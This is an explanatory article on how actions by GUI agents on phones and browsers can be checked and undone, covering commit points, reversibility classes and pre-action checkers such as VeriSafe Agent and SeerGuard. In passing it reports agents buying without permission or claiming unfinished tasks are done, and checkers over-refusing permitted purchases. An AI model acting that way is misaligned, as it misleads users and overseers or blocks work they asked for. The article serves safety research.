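# Verifying and reversing actions by AI agents in graphical user interfaces

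## How agents operate screens and what their actions leave behind

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI) by reading the screen and sending taps, clicks and keystrokes. *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk* (Wu and Yang, 2026) describes such agents on websites, in mobile apps and on desktop computers. People use them to order groceries, book rides and fill in forms. Verifying an agent's action means finding out whether it did what the user wanted, and reversing it means putting things back as they were. Both can be difficult when the agent taps something in an app, because the tap may change a record on a company's server while the user sees only a new screen.

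Software that presses buttons on a person's behalf is older than language models. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) describes its earlier forms: test scripts, shortcut apps such as Tasker, and robotic process automation, in which a program replays a recording of a worker's actions. Such scripts tend to break when a designer moves a button. A language model can look for the button on the changed screen, and it can start from an instruction in ordinary words. According to the paper, developers have agents work through the screen because every app has one, while many apps offer no open application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program commands another.

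### The loop of a GUI agent

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets out the basic loop in roughly these steps:

1. The developer's program sends the model a task in plain language.
2. The model returns one or more actions from a short list: click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait, take a screenshot.
3. The program carries out these actions in order.
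4. The program captures the updated screen and sends the image back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns no further action, only a final answer or a request that the user take over.

The model proposes actions, and the program around it, called a harness, executes them on the device. Schmid's *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* describes the same arrangement for a Google model on an Android phone. A person or another piece of software can therefore stop a proposed action before the harness executes it.

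In OpenAI's version, several actions may run before the harness takes the next screenshot. If a dialog opens and closes during such a batch, the log may record the coordinates of a tap but have no screenshot showing what was there.

### What the agent can and cannot observe

An agent's usual input is a screenshot, which works with any app but contains little structure. For example, a screenshot can show the word "Send", but usually not whether the word labels an enabled button, or what change on the screen would prove that pressing it had worked (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026, *TACTILE*). Many apps also maintain an accessibility tree, a structured description of the elements on the screen that exists mainly for screen readers and other assistive technology. The tree gives each element's role (such as button or text field), name, value and state. After a tap, an agent with access to the tree can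 read whether a box is now ticked instead of judging from the screenshot.

TACTILE is a software layer that offers an agent the accessibility tree first, then text recognized in the screenshot, and the screenshot alone as a last resort. It raised the share of Mac desktop tasks that OpenAI's Codex agent completed within 100 steps from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about ten percentage points where apps exposed useful accessibility data and under six where they did not. This difference would be expected if screenshots lack structure, but the experiment measured completed tasks, not how often an agent mistook a failed step for a success. Liu and colleagues warn that real accessibility trees are often incomplete, out of date or misleading.

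Pixels and the element tree show an agent the app's interface, not the records on its server. When a cinema's app displays "Booking confirmed", for example, the agent sees the message but not the booking, which is an entry in a database on the cinema's server. A seat that looks free may have been taken a second ago. If the screen freezes after a payment, the agent can't tell from the image whether the payment went through, and tapping again could charge the user twice.

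Other apps are mostly out of view as well. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes how a preinstalled assistant operates apps on an Android phone. The user gives permission, the system runs the chosen apps on a virtual display (a screen that exists only in software), and the assistant captures screenshots and simulates taps, swipes and typing. One session covers at most six apps. Google presents this restriction as a protection, because the agent cannot reach the rest of the device, but it also gives the agent less evidence of what its actions did. The cinema's email arrives in a mail app and the bank's alert in a banking app, so the agent receives neither unless the session includes those apps.

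### Phones and browsers in late 2026

Google's Gemini task automation for phones began in March 2026 with six apps for rides and food. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by November 12, the list of permitted apps that Google's servers send to phones had 134 entries, 20 of them only in a test version of Android. Not every listed app works yet. Google names event tickets as one intended task, and the list includes BookMyShow, an Indian ticketing app. In a trial with the food-delivery app Zomato, Gemini found the dish, chose the portion, added it to the cart with a free dessert, and stopped for the user to pay. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) reports that Gemini also stopped for the user to pay in trials of grocery and coffee orders.

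Google's "auto browse" feature lets Gemini act on web pages in Chrome. Kanchwala's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* gives event parking, long forms and a week's groceries as Google's examples, and recommends letting the agent fill the cart but leaving payment to the user. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a task that runs in a remote browser can continue after the user closes the device.

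The product's designers chose to make the agent stop before payment, but not every Gemini service has this limit. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, reports that Gemini Tasks, a related service that became free in six countries in November, can make purchases and telephone businesses for the user. Google warns in *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* that even the phone feature might complete a purchase without permission, or report a task as done when it is not. Google holds the user responsible for such mistakes.

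### Two cinema tickets

Suppose a user tells a phone agent to buy two adult tickets for a 7 pm film, for at most $40 in total, with the card stored in the cinema's app. The agent opens the app and selects the cinema, the film, the date and the 7 pm showing. It sets the number of adult tickets to two and chooses two seats. The app then shows a summary with the showing, the seats, any booking fee, the total and the card. The agent taps "Pay". The cinema's server charges the card and issues the tickets, the app shows a code for the door, and a receipt arrives by email.

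Mistakes can enter at almost any step. The agent may pick a branch across town, or tomorrow's 7 pm showing. A booking fee may raise the total from $38 to $41. Up to the summary screen, these problems are easy to fix because the agent can go back or the user can abandon the order. Even then, the app may hold the seats for a few minutes, and Google notes that an order the agent prepares but the user never completes can stay in the cart.

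The tap on "Pay" is different because it is the commit point, the last action before an effect leaves the user's control. After the tap, the user can no longer change the outcome alone and needs the cinema or the bank to cooperate.

Commit points are not always labeled. OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive data into a form as transmission. A web page can send the contents of a field before anyone presses "Submit", and in that case the typing is the commit point. A single task may also contain several commit points. An agent that taps "Agree" on a data-sharing notice on its way to the seat map has passed one before any payment is involved.

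### Artifacts and effects

What there is to check after an agent acts depends on whether its work ends in an artifact or only in an effect. An artifact is a product of that work that someone can examine directly, such as a file or a code change. An effect is a change that an action makes in the world, whether or not it leaves an artifact.

A coding agent normally produces an artifact, an edited copy of a project's code. A developer can read the proposed change line by line and run tests on it before merging it into the main version, so the code they review is the same code that will go into use. If they reject it, the main version stays as it was. In the cinema purchase, the user wanted two seats at a certain hour, but there was no record of the purchase to review until the charge went through.

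The results of many screen tasks are easy to check, because a GUI agent that builds a spreadsheet or diagram by clicking still leaves a file that a program can parse. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) emphasizes this point and concludes that agents should command such software directly and keep the screen as a fallback. The paper limits its claim to software with enough internals that can be inspected. It concedes that screen control may remain necessary where the state is opaque and the result appears only as pixels, which is usually the case for a cinema's app from the user's side.

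Even if the cinema offered an API, the purchase would not be an artifact. The agent would get back a structured confirmation instead of a picture of one, which is better evidence, but the money would still have moved. A coding agent also produces an effect when it runs a command to delete a live database, and no reviewer can inspect that deletion before it happens unless something holds the command back.

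### What a purchase leaves

An agent's actions in a graphical interface can leave records to inspect. A ticket purchase, for example, leaves a confirmation screen, a receipt, an entry in the app's order history and a line on the bank statement. The harness may also keep a log. TACTILE records the observation, the chosen target, the action and the result at each step.

The receipt is the most useful of these to an ordinary user. The cinema's system produces it independently of the agent, and the user can check it against the original instruction (two adults, 7 pm, $40). But it is made after the purchase, so reading it can't prevent a mistake. It also covers only what the cinema sold. If the agent accepted marketing messages or changed the default card along the way, the receipt probably won't show it. The harness's log does cover the steps, but it records only what was on the screen, so it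 misses anything the screen didn't show.

When an app shows a summary page before payment, a person can check the purchase before any money moves, which is presumably why Google's phone agent stops there. This check is weaker than a code review, because a developer reads the same code that gets merged, while the summary page is only the app's statement of what it is about to do. Whether the charge matches the summary depends on the cinema's system. Many other actions, such as tapping a switch in a settings menu, take effect immediately, with no summary page.

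### Inspectable is not the same as reversible

The receipt also shows that an action can be inspectable or reversible without being both, though people often conflate the two properties. Here, an action is inspectable if it leaves something a person can examine without already knowing where to look. It is reversible if someone with the authority can restore the earlier state exactly before outsiders have seen or acted on the change. Reversibility comes in degrees, but treating it as yes or no is enough to distinguish the cases.

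| | Reversible | Not reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectable | A draft file. The user can open it, read it and delete it. | A purchase with a receipt. The user can see what the agent bought, but a refund would offset the charge without erasing it. |
| Not readily inspectable | A setting changed deep in an app. One tap restores it, once somebody notices. | A consent button tapped on a passing screen. No receipt follows, and withdrawal does not call back data that has already gone out. |

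Turning on location sharing is more harmful than its place in the table suggests. Switching it off again restores the setting but not the privacy lost in the weeks it was on, so the action is reversible only until someone outside receives the data. Even an action that is easy to undo can do harm if nobody notices it in time.

Companies' rules follow this division only loosely. OpenAI recommends asking the user immediately before any financial transaction or change to sharing settings. For browser permission prompts and third-party "are you sure?" warnings, it accepts permission the user gave at the start of the task. Google is stricter in a related case, since Chrome's agent may ask the user to take over when a site's terms of service need to be accepted. Purchases deserve strict treatment, but the user at least finds out about a purchase afterwards, while a permission that an agent grants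 on a passing screen may never come to the user's attention.

### Before, at and after the commit point

A check can take place at three moments. The first is before the commit point, when the user or a program can examine the agent's intended steps, the screen it is working on and the contents of the cart. Corrections take the least effort at this stage, but the evidence covers only the agent's planned actions and the terms the app displays, and a price or a seat's availability can change before the agent commits.

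At the commit point, the harness holds back the tap on "Pay" until a person or a program has approved it. By now the showing, seats and total are on the screen together, and the purchase can still be stopped. OpenAI advises developers to let the agent do all the safe work it can and pause exactly where the next action would create a risk outside the system. However, the approval then depends on a single check of one screen, possibly while a seat reservation is running out.

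After the commit point, the receipt, order history and bank statement show what happened. The user now has the best evidence but the least power to change the outcome. For example, if the agent has wrongly picked tomorrow's 7 pm showing, a user who notices at the seat map can correct the date with one tap on the calendar, while one who notices at "Pay" has to start again. A user who notices only on the receipt already has two tickets for the wrong night and has to rely on the cinema's refund rules.

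## Which actions can be undone

When a user learns only from the receipt that the tickets are for the wrong night, the remedy depends on the kind of action the agent took.

- An action is reversible, as already explained, if an authorized person can restore the earlier state exactly before outsiders see the change. Switching the cinema's app to dark mode is an example.
- An action is compensable if nobody can erase its effect but a further action can offset it at a known, bounded cost. Buying tickets that the cinema will refund for a $3 fee is an example.
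- An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state or offset the effect. Sending a photo of a passport to a stranger is an example.

Under these definitions, whether an action can be undone depends on its effect, not on which buttons the app offers. For example, an app may have a "Delete" option for a message that the recipient has already read, but using it changes only what is on the screen.

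### Real actions and compensating steps

Database designers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that a system completes either as a whole or not at all. The system writes the old value of each record to a log before changing it. If the transaction fails halfway, the system works backwards through the log to restore the old values. Restoring them does not reverse any effects the transaction has already had outside the database.

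Gray sorted actions by how a system should treat them when a transaction fails. The system need not undo "unprotected" actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo "protected" actions, such as an ordinary database update. "Real" actions, such as a cash machine paying out notes, cannot be undone. Gray's rule was to delay every real action until the transaction commits, meaning that the system declares it complete and permanent. An agent buying cinema tickets follows the same order if it fills the cart first and leaves "Pay" until last, although it has no log for rolling back the cinema's database.

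After a transaction commits, only a further transaction can correct it. If an employer has underpaid someone, for example, the remedy is a second payment. Gray called this a compensating transaction, and gave the example of a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels the trip. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each company treats its own booking as finished, so the agent has to cancel them one by one. Gray proposed that each booking return the details needed to cancel it, which the system would keep in a log. As a last resort, the compensating step could be a message asking a person for help.

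Long transactions tie up a database and delay shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run between them. The database system guarantees that either every step of the saga completes or compensating transactions amend the part that was done.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) points out that compensating for a transaction leaves the database in a consistent state, but not necessarily the state it would have been in if the transaction had never happened. In the paper's example, a customer returns goods to a shop, which may give a full refund or only store credit. The sale may also have prompted an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and the shop has to decide separately what to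 do about each.

Compensation also protects other people's work. Suppose one transaction changes a record, another changes it again, and then the first fails. Gray held that the later change should survive. Restoring the old value would erase the later change, so exact restoration is safe only while nobody has built on the new state.

### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adapts these ideas to AI agents and defines five classes, R0 to R4, for the software tools that agents call. The right-hand column below shows how the classes apply to a phone.

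| Class | What recovery takes | Example on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Opening the list of films |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen replaced | Changing the app's language |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to a state the user accepts | Buying tickets that are refundable for a fixed fee |
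| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting an account that customer service may restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Sending a private photo to the wrong person |

R1, R2 and R4 correspond to reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. R3 covers actions whose effects someone may be able to repair, but nobody can say in advance what that will take. An agent deciding whether to tap a button should probably treat R3 actions as irreversible, because it can't count on recovery.

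For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require three conditions:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The person on whose behalf the agent acts can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. If an agent overwrites a private note in an app that keeps no old versions, the user can still edit the note and nobody else has seen it, but the old text is gone. If an agent gives up the user's administrator role in a shared account, the account's history records the old role, but only another administrator can grant it again, even if nobody has acted on the change yet. If an agent adds a photo to a public album, the user knows what the album looked like before and can remove the photo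 in seconds, but a stranger may already have saved a copy.

The classes cover only calls that succeed as requested, not malfunctions. This is a significant limit for GUI agents, which can tap the wrong button. If an agent taps "Send" instead of "Save", the class for saving does not indicate the possible damage. An action with several effects is classed by the effect that is hardest to undo.

### How far people agree on the labels

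Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents call outside software. They labeled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are labeled irreversible and only 49 (24%) restorable or compensable. These figures don't reflect how often agents use each tool. An agent may call a file editor many times and never call the tool that deletes an account. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance.

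Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148, Sufi gave 75 the same rating as the registry, and rated 67 as harder to undo and six as easier. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and, for 139 of the tools, approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. At least one of the proposed ratings was wrong. The AI rated a browser search tool R0 even though the tool could also write a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so the match rate for the whole registry could be quite different.

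The reviewer and the registry disagreed most about whether an action can be fully reversed. The sample contained all 31 tools that the registry labels R1, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating, so at most two of the 31 kept their label. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might observe a change and who could carry out the recovery. Those assumptions depend on the setting in which someone uses a tool, and two careful reviewers could make different ones.

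MCP lets a tool's developer attach hints about whether the tool only reads data, may destroy data, or reaches beyond a closed system, among other things, but these hints can't express compensation. Compensation is a relation between two actions, usually with a price and a deadline. Because each hint is a yes-or-no property of a single tool, a developer can't use it to identify the second action or state its price.

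Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes to compare them with their registry. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other tool that reaches outside a closed system becomes R4. The remaining tools become R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they are not. A ticket-booking tool is therefore R4 whether or not the cinema gives refunds. The converted hints differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints. These included all 13 tools classed as R2 in the registry, of which 11 became R4 and two became R1. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry were marked read-only in their hints.

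### From tool calls to taps

A tool call has a name and arguments, such as "delete event" and the event's number, while a tap has only a pair of coordinates. Depending on the screen, a tap near the bottom of the cinema's app might open the seat map (R0), save a display preference (R1), pay for refundable tickets (R2) or send the booking to a contact (R4).

The three conditions for restoration apply unchanged to taps because they concern an action's effect. The registry can't be used for taps, since a tap has no stable name to look up. The closest equivalent is a set of rules that Waghmare and Sufi wrote for tools whose effect depends on their arguments. Each tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and a rule lowers the class only for a narrowly defined form of the call. For a tap, the button's label, the current screen and the app would have to serve as the arguments.

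Waghmare and Sufi put any call they don't recognize in R4. This is prudent when an agent has a few dozen tools, but it is harder to apply to graphical interfaces, because an agent that treated every unfamiliar button as irreversible would have to stop on most screens.

Phones have no universal undo. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) describes a training task in which a model sees the screen before and after an action and picks the action that would undo it. The wrong answers never include the Back button, because its function varies so much between apps that it might be correct. After a payment, pressing Back normally changes the screen but does not cancel the order.

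### Four hard cases

A message that the agent sends by mistake and then deletes is R4 under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, which treat any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can remove the stored copy. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts screen gestures into the same three degrees but counts a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation message can follow it. Each classification is reasonable for some messages, depending on whether the harm lies in what the recipient may do next or in what they now know. If the agent tells a friend the wrong start time for a film, a correction offsets the mistake as long as the friend reads it in time. If the agent sends the friend someone's medical results, no second message helps.

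Some actions can also be undone only for a limited time. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) included deadlines in their classification of phone actions after experts pointed out that some messaging apps let the sender retract a message for only about two minutes. Under the definition used here, retracting an unread message within that time reverses the action of sending it. But the sender often can't be sure nobody read it, since a preview may have appeared on a locked phone.

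Closing a browser tab that holds an unfinished draft involves no one else, but the draft is recoverable only if the browser or website saved it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text typed in a rich-text editor. If the page had saved every keystroke, the draft survived in all three. The registry gives "close tab" a single label, R3, even though the command can destroy an hour's writing on some pages and do no harm on others.

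The cinema booking with a cancellation fee is a clear case of compensation, as long as the fee is known before the purchase. If two tickets cost $38 and the cinema keeps $3, the user gets $35 back and can judge beforehand whether that is acceptable. If refunds are at the manager's discretion, the purchase is R3, because the user can't know the cost. If the cinema refuses all refunds, the user has no compensating step within the app, though the bank may still accept a dispute. The class can also change over time. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about parcels, which a customer can cancel before shipping but has to send back afterwards.

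Cancelling a purchase is sometimes harder to undo than the purchase itself. If an agent mistakenly cancels two tickets the user wanted, another customer may take the seats within a minute. The user can buy two more tickets, but they may not be together or for the same showing.

Calendar changes that notify guests show a weakness in the R classes. If an agent moves a meeting from 3 pm to 4 pm and then moves it back, the calendar entry is as it was, but the guests have received two emails, and one guest may have given up another appointment. Waghmare and Sufi classify such changes by whether the entry is recoverable and disregard incidental notifications, so they put this change in R1. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification would choose a higher class.

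Their convention is practical because so much online software notifies somebody that a strict reading would leave R1 nearly empty. But it conflicts with their own condition that no outsider has acted on the change. For an agent that manages someone's calendar, it is safer to call a change reversible only until a guest sees it, and compensable after that if an apology and a corrected invitation would resolve the problem.

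### Whether models can tell

An agent that could recognize an irreversible tap in advance could take more care over it. Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of this ability. They first held workshops with 12 experts, who found reversibility more complicated than the researchers had assumed. The resulting scheme has five categories: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, reversible in several steps before a deadline, reversible to a degree that depends on the stage of the process, and irreversible without outside help. It separately records whether undoing an action leaves traces, such as a confirmation email.

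15 participants recorded 250 sequences of actions in real phone apps, choosing things they would not want an AI to do unsupervised. Trained annotators labeled these along with samples from two older collections, which consisted mostly of browsing. The first two annotators agreed on the reversibility category only 55.5% of the time, but on whether undoing would leave traces 90.5% of the time. A third annotator resolved their disagreements.

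The researchers then gave the sequences to five models, including versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Accuracy on reversibility ranged from 46.56% to 67.13%, depending on the model and the prompt. These scores are hard to interpret, because an answer that differs from the label may still match one annotator's. On the overall impact of an action (minimal, moderate or significant), annotators agreed 95% of the time, and the best model reached 58.37%. That is a weak result, since always answering "moderate" would have scored around 49%. Some errors were overly cautious, as when GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant.

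Later tests are larger but use different labels. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,939 actions on 193 websites, which annotators marked as safe, low risk or high risk. The models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, labelled fewer than 60% of the actions correctly and caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. Training on the data raised the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. Zheng and colleagues consider 76% still too low for high-stakes use.

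WebGuard's high-risk label covers actions that are "significant or irreversible", so it doesn't separate irreversible actions from other significant ones. Scheduling a test drive has this label even though the user could normally cancel the appointment by phone. A model could therefore learn to recognize serious actions without learning which of them a user can undo.

A newer phone test has the same limitation. *SeerGuard* (2026) reports results on MobileRisk, a set of 102 unsafe task recordings and 102 safe ones. GPT-5.1 classified 67.6% of them correctly and caught 58.8% of the unsafe ones. A separate test measured how well models predict what an action on a screen will do. GPT-5.1 answered 72.7% of these questions correctly and people answered 83.2%. SeerGuard's own model, trained to predict the consequences of actions, scored between the two. GPT-5.1 is well behind the strongest models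 of late 2026, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do. But people also got about one in six questions wrong, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the screens.

One response is to improve the labels. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a small model that runs on the phone and checks an agent's actions. Its developers trained it on effects they had verified in the apps' underlying records, rather than on annotators' opinions about what a tap would do. These records can show that an order exists or a setting changed, but not how much a cancelled appointment matters to the person who made it.

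*Computer Control by Agentic Systems with World Models of User Interfaces* (Hartmann and Carbune, 2025) proposes that agents learn to estimate how reversible their actions are. The agent would predict this along with each action, carry out reversible actions at once, and reconsider irreversible ones before acting. During training, a wrong action would be penalized more if it was also irreversible. This would focus the agent's effort on actions that can't be undone, but an agent that mistook an irreversible tap for a reversible one would carry it out without reconsidering.

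A screenshot doesn't show an app's records, so even a very capable model may be unable to tell whether the app keeps old versions of a note or whether a guest has opened an invitation. Whether the cinema purchase can be undone depends on the refund policy. If the payment screen doesn't show the policy, the agent can read the cinema's terms before it taps "Pay".

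## Checking an action before it is carried out

Suppose the agent has read the refund terms, the order summary is on the screen, and the next action is a tap on "Pay". A pre-action check tests that tap before the harness executes it, while a post-action check tests the result. The post-action check has the best evidence, but it comes too late to stop a payment. A pre-action check can stop the payment but has to predict what the tap will do, as *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes.

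Lee and colleagues add that this prediction can be as hard as choosing the action, or harder. If the agent has mistaken "Pay" for a button that opens another page, a second model looking at the same screenshot may make the same mistake. Researchers have tried to address this by having the app report what a tap will change, by training models to predict or judge that change, and by estimating the risk of each tap and limiting how much risk is allowed.

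### Rules that the app helps to check

VeriSafe Agent, which Lee and colleagues presented at the MobiCom conference in 2025, sits between a GUI agent and the apps it operates. It works in five steps:

1. An app's developer declares the states that matter, such as the details of an order, and the variables each state contains. The developer also writes triggers, short pieces of code that specify how a tap on a given button will change those variables.
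2. The user gives an instruction, and a language model translates it into rules of the form "conditions imply objective", using the declared states.
3. A program checks the syntax of the rules. Another model translates them back into ordinary language, and a third compares the result with the original instruction. Any errors go back to the first model for correction.
4. When the agent taps a button, a wrapper around the button's code intercepts the tap and reports the expected state before that code runs.
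5. VeriSafe Agent compares the expected state with the rules and either lets the button's code run or sends feedback to the agent.

Logicians call rules of this form Horn clauses and write them as p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → o. Each p is a condition, ∧ means "and", and o is the objective that the agent may carry out once every condition holds. An objective can also be a condition in another rule, which puts the steps of a task in order. If the app has not yet reported a variable, any condition on it counts as false.

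VeriSafe Agent gives feedback in two strengths. After every reported change, it tests each condition that the change affects. If one is false, the agent receives soft feedback, a warning that the action may be a mistake. If the agent proposes the same action again, VeriSafe Agent allows it, because a false condition may only be an intermediate step. In Lee and colleagues' example, an agent buying three apples has to reach quantities of one and two first.

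VeriSafe Agent applies a stricter test to critical actions, which would directly achieve an objective such as a reservation or a payment. It allows such an action only if every condition in the rule holds. Otherwise, it blocks the action, no matter how often the GUI agent tries it, and lists the unmet conditions.

### The cinema purchase as rules

Suppose the film is called *M* and the user means today's showing. The instruction to buy two adult tickets for at most $40 with the stored card could become these two rules:

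```
R1: Showing(film = "M", date = Today, time = 19:00)
    ∧ Order(adult_tickets = 2, other_tickets = 0, total ≤ 40)
    ∧ Payment(card = Stored)
    → Pay

R2: Pay ∧ BookingResult(success = True) → Done
```

When the agent raises the number of adult tickets from zero to one, the condition on the order is false, so the agent gets a warning that it can ignore. Suppose a booking fee later raises the total from $38 to $41. When the agent taps "Pay", the wrapper reports the new total, and VeriSafe Agent blocks the tap before the app sends the order to the cinema's server. The agent can't pay for these seats, but it can look for cheaper ones.

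The booking result in R2 can only be checked after the action, because nobody can know in advance whether the server will accept the payment. For such outcomes, the developer has the app report the new state afterward.

The rules cover only what the translation puts into them. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a simplified rule for booking a film at 7 pm. The rule contains a title and a time but no date, so tomorrow's 7 pm showing would satisfy it. The user's instruction didn't say "today" or give any other date, so translating the rule back into ordinary language might not expose the gap, though a user who reviewed the rules as a plan might notice it. The check also misses a box for marketing messages that the agent ticks along the way, unless the developer declared the box as a state and the translation turned it into a condition.

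Comparing text also introduces some uncertainty. An app may display "January 1st" where the user wrote "Jan 01", so VeriSafe Agent converts both phrases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and treats them as equal if their similarity reaches 0.7. The titles of two films in the same series might be similar enough to be treated as equal.

### How well the rules worked

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions for 18 widely used apps. For 150 of them, the recorded actions matched the instruction. For the other 150, the researchers changed a detail of the instruction so that the actions no longer matched, for example by replacing "top-selling books" with "newly released books".

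VeriSafe Agent judged between 94.3% and 98.33% of the tasks correctly, depending on the variant. The better variant started with a stored list of suitable conditions for each instruction. It raised false alarms on four of the 150 correct tasks (2.7%) and missed one of the 150 wrong ones (0.7%).

The researchers also tried a simpler pre-action check, in which the language model GPT-4o reviewed each proposed action. On the hardest instructions, which took 19 steps on average, it wrongly flagged 60% of the correct tasks. VeriSafe Agent also used GPT-4o, but only to translate the instruction at the start. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better in both roles.

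In a live trial on 25 hard instructions, the agent completed 10 without help. With VeriSafe Agent's feedback, it completed 19 or 23, depending on the variant. Feedback from the reviewing model did not help it complete any of the tasks it had failed. VeriSafe Agent's feedback may have helped more because it lists the exact conditions that remain unmet.

### What an alarm means when most tasks are correct

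Half of the tasks in the test were wrong, but a good agent would get far fewer wrong in ordinary use. Suppose an agent fails at 5% of 1,000 tasks. With the test's error rates, VeriSafe Agent would catch an average of 49.65 of the 50 wrong tasks. It would also flag 2.7% of the 950 correct ones, or about 26, so about a third of the tasks it flagged would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates.

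| Share of tasks the agent gets wrong | Wrong tasks flagged, per 1,000 | Correct tasks flagged, per 1,000 | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 497 | 14 | 97% |
| 5% | 50 | 26 | 66% |
| 1% | 10 | 27 | 27% |

As agents improve, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the check stays as accurate as before. The figures are also uncertain because they rest on only five errors by the check. Given four false alarms in 150 tasks, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 7%. Given one miss, the true miss rate could be almost 4%.

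The results may also be weaker outside the test. The researchers created the wrong tasks on purpose, and each one conflicted with a detail of the instruction, which is the kind of error the rules are designed to find. Real agents also make mistakes that the instruction doesn't cover, such as changing the default card.

The researchers did not have the source code for the apps, which were commercial products, so they annotated the screens by hand with the states and triggers that a developer would have declared. The test therefore shows how well the method works when every app has been described carefully, but not whether developers would write such descriptions.

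VeriSafe Agent can't check actions in an app unless the developer writes code that defines the app's states. Lee and colleagues estimate that this takes only 5 to 10 lines per state, but a company that wants to keep agents out of its app has no reason to write them. The developer also has to choose how detailed to make the states, since too much detail causes false alarms and too little lets mistakes through. A language model could define the states automatically, but Lee and colleagues warn that its errors would then undermine the check.

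The most serious weakness of VeriSafe Agent may be that it relies on the agent it checks to flag critical actions. The agent flags an action when it intends that action to achieve an objective. If it mistakes "Pay" for a button that leads to another summary page, it will not flag the tap, which then receives at most a warning and goes through on the second attempt. The strict test may therefore be missing just when the agent has misunderstood the screen. It would be safer for the developer to mark the button as critical, since the developer knows which button charges the card.

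### Predicting the next screen

*SeerGuard* describes a check that needs no help from the app's developer. SeerGuard first screens the user's instruction and refuses openly harmful requests. It then checks each action the agent proposes using a world model, which is a model trained to predict how an action will change an environment. Given the task, the screenshot and the action, the world model describes the likely next screen in words, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a short reason. If the label is "unsafe", SeerGuard refuses to continue the task.

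The prediction is a description rather than a picture because generating images is slow and a safety judgment rarely depends on a screen's exact appearance. The developers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 148,000 examples, including screens paired with actions, general examples of harmful requests, and invented descriptions of risky phone actions.

In the prediction test mentioned earlier, the resulting model answered 76.2% of the questions correctly. On MobileRisk, its precision and recall imply that it caught 81 of the 102 unsafe recordings and wrongly flagged 41 of the 102 safe ones.

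A larger test used 250 phone tasks, 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks completed from about 37% to 13%. It also raised the share of low-risk tasks refused from about 1% to 22% and lowered the share completed from 92% to 65%. These percentages are calculated from the published weighted scores.

This check would be a poor fit for the cinema purchase. In one of SeerGuard's training examples, the task is to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon and the proposed action is a tap on the checkout button. The tap is labeled "unsafe" as an unauthorized payment, although the user asked for the purchase. A model trained on such examples might well stop the agent from paying for the right tickets. It might also stop a payment for the wrong night, but because it classed the payment as unauthorized, not because the date was wrong. SeerGuard's labels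 indicate whether an action is dangerous, whereas VeriSafe Agent's rules test whether it is what the user asked for.

### Trained critics

A critic is a model that judges another model's output. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents GUI-Critic-R1, a critic that gives an agent feedback on an action before the agent carries it out. The abstract names deletions and payments as the irreversible outcomes that this feedback should help to avoid.

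*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes a critic that checks a proposed action before it is carried out. The critic takes the user's instruction, the current screen, the proposed action and the task history, and outputs a score of 0 or 1 with the reasoning behind it. On a sample of 200 steps, its scores matched human experts' judgments 88.7% of the time.

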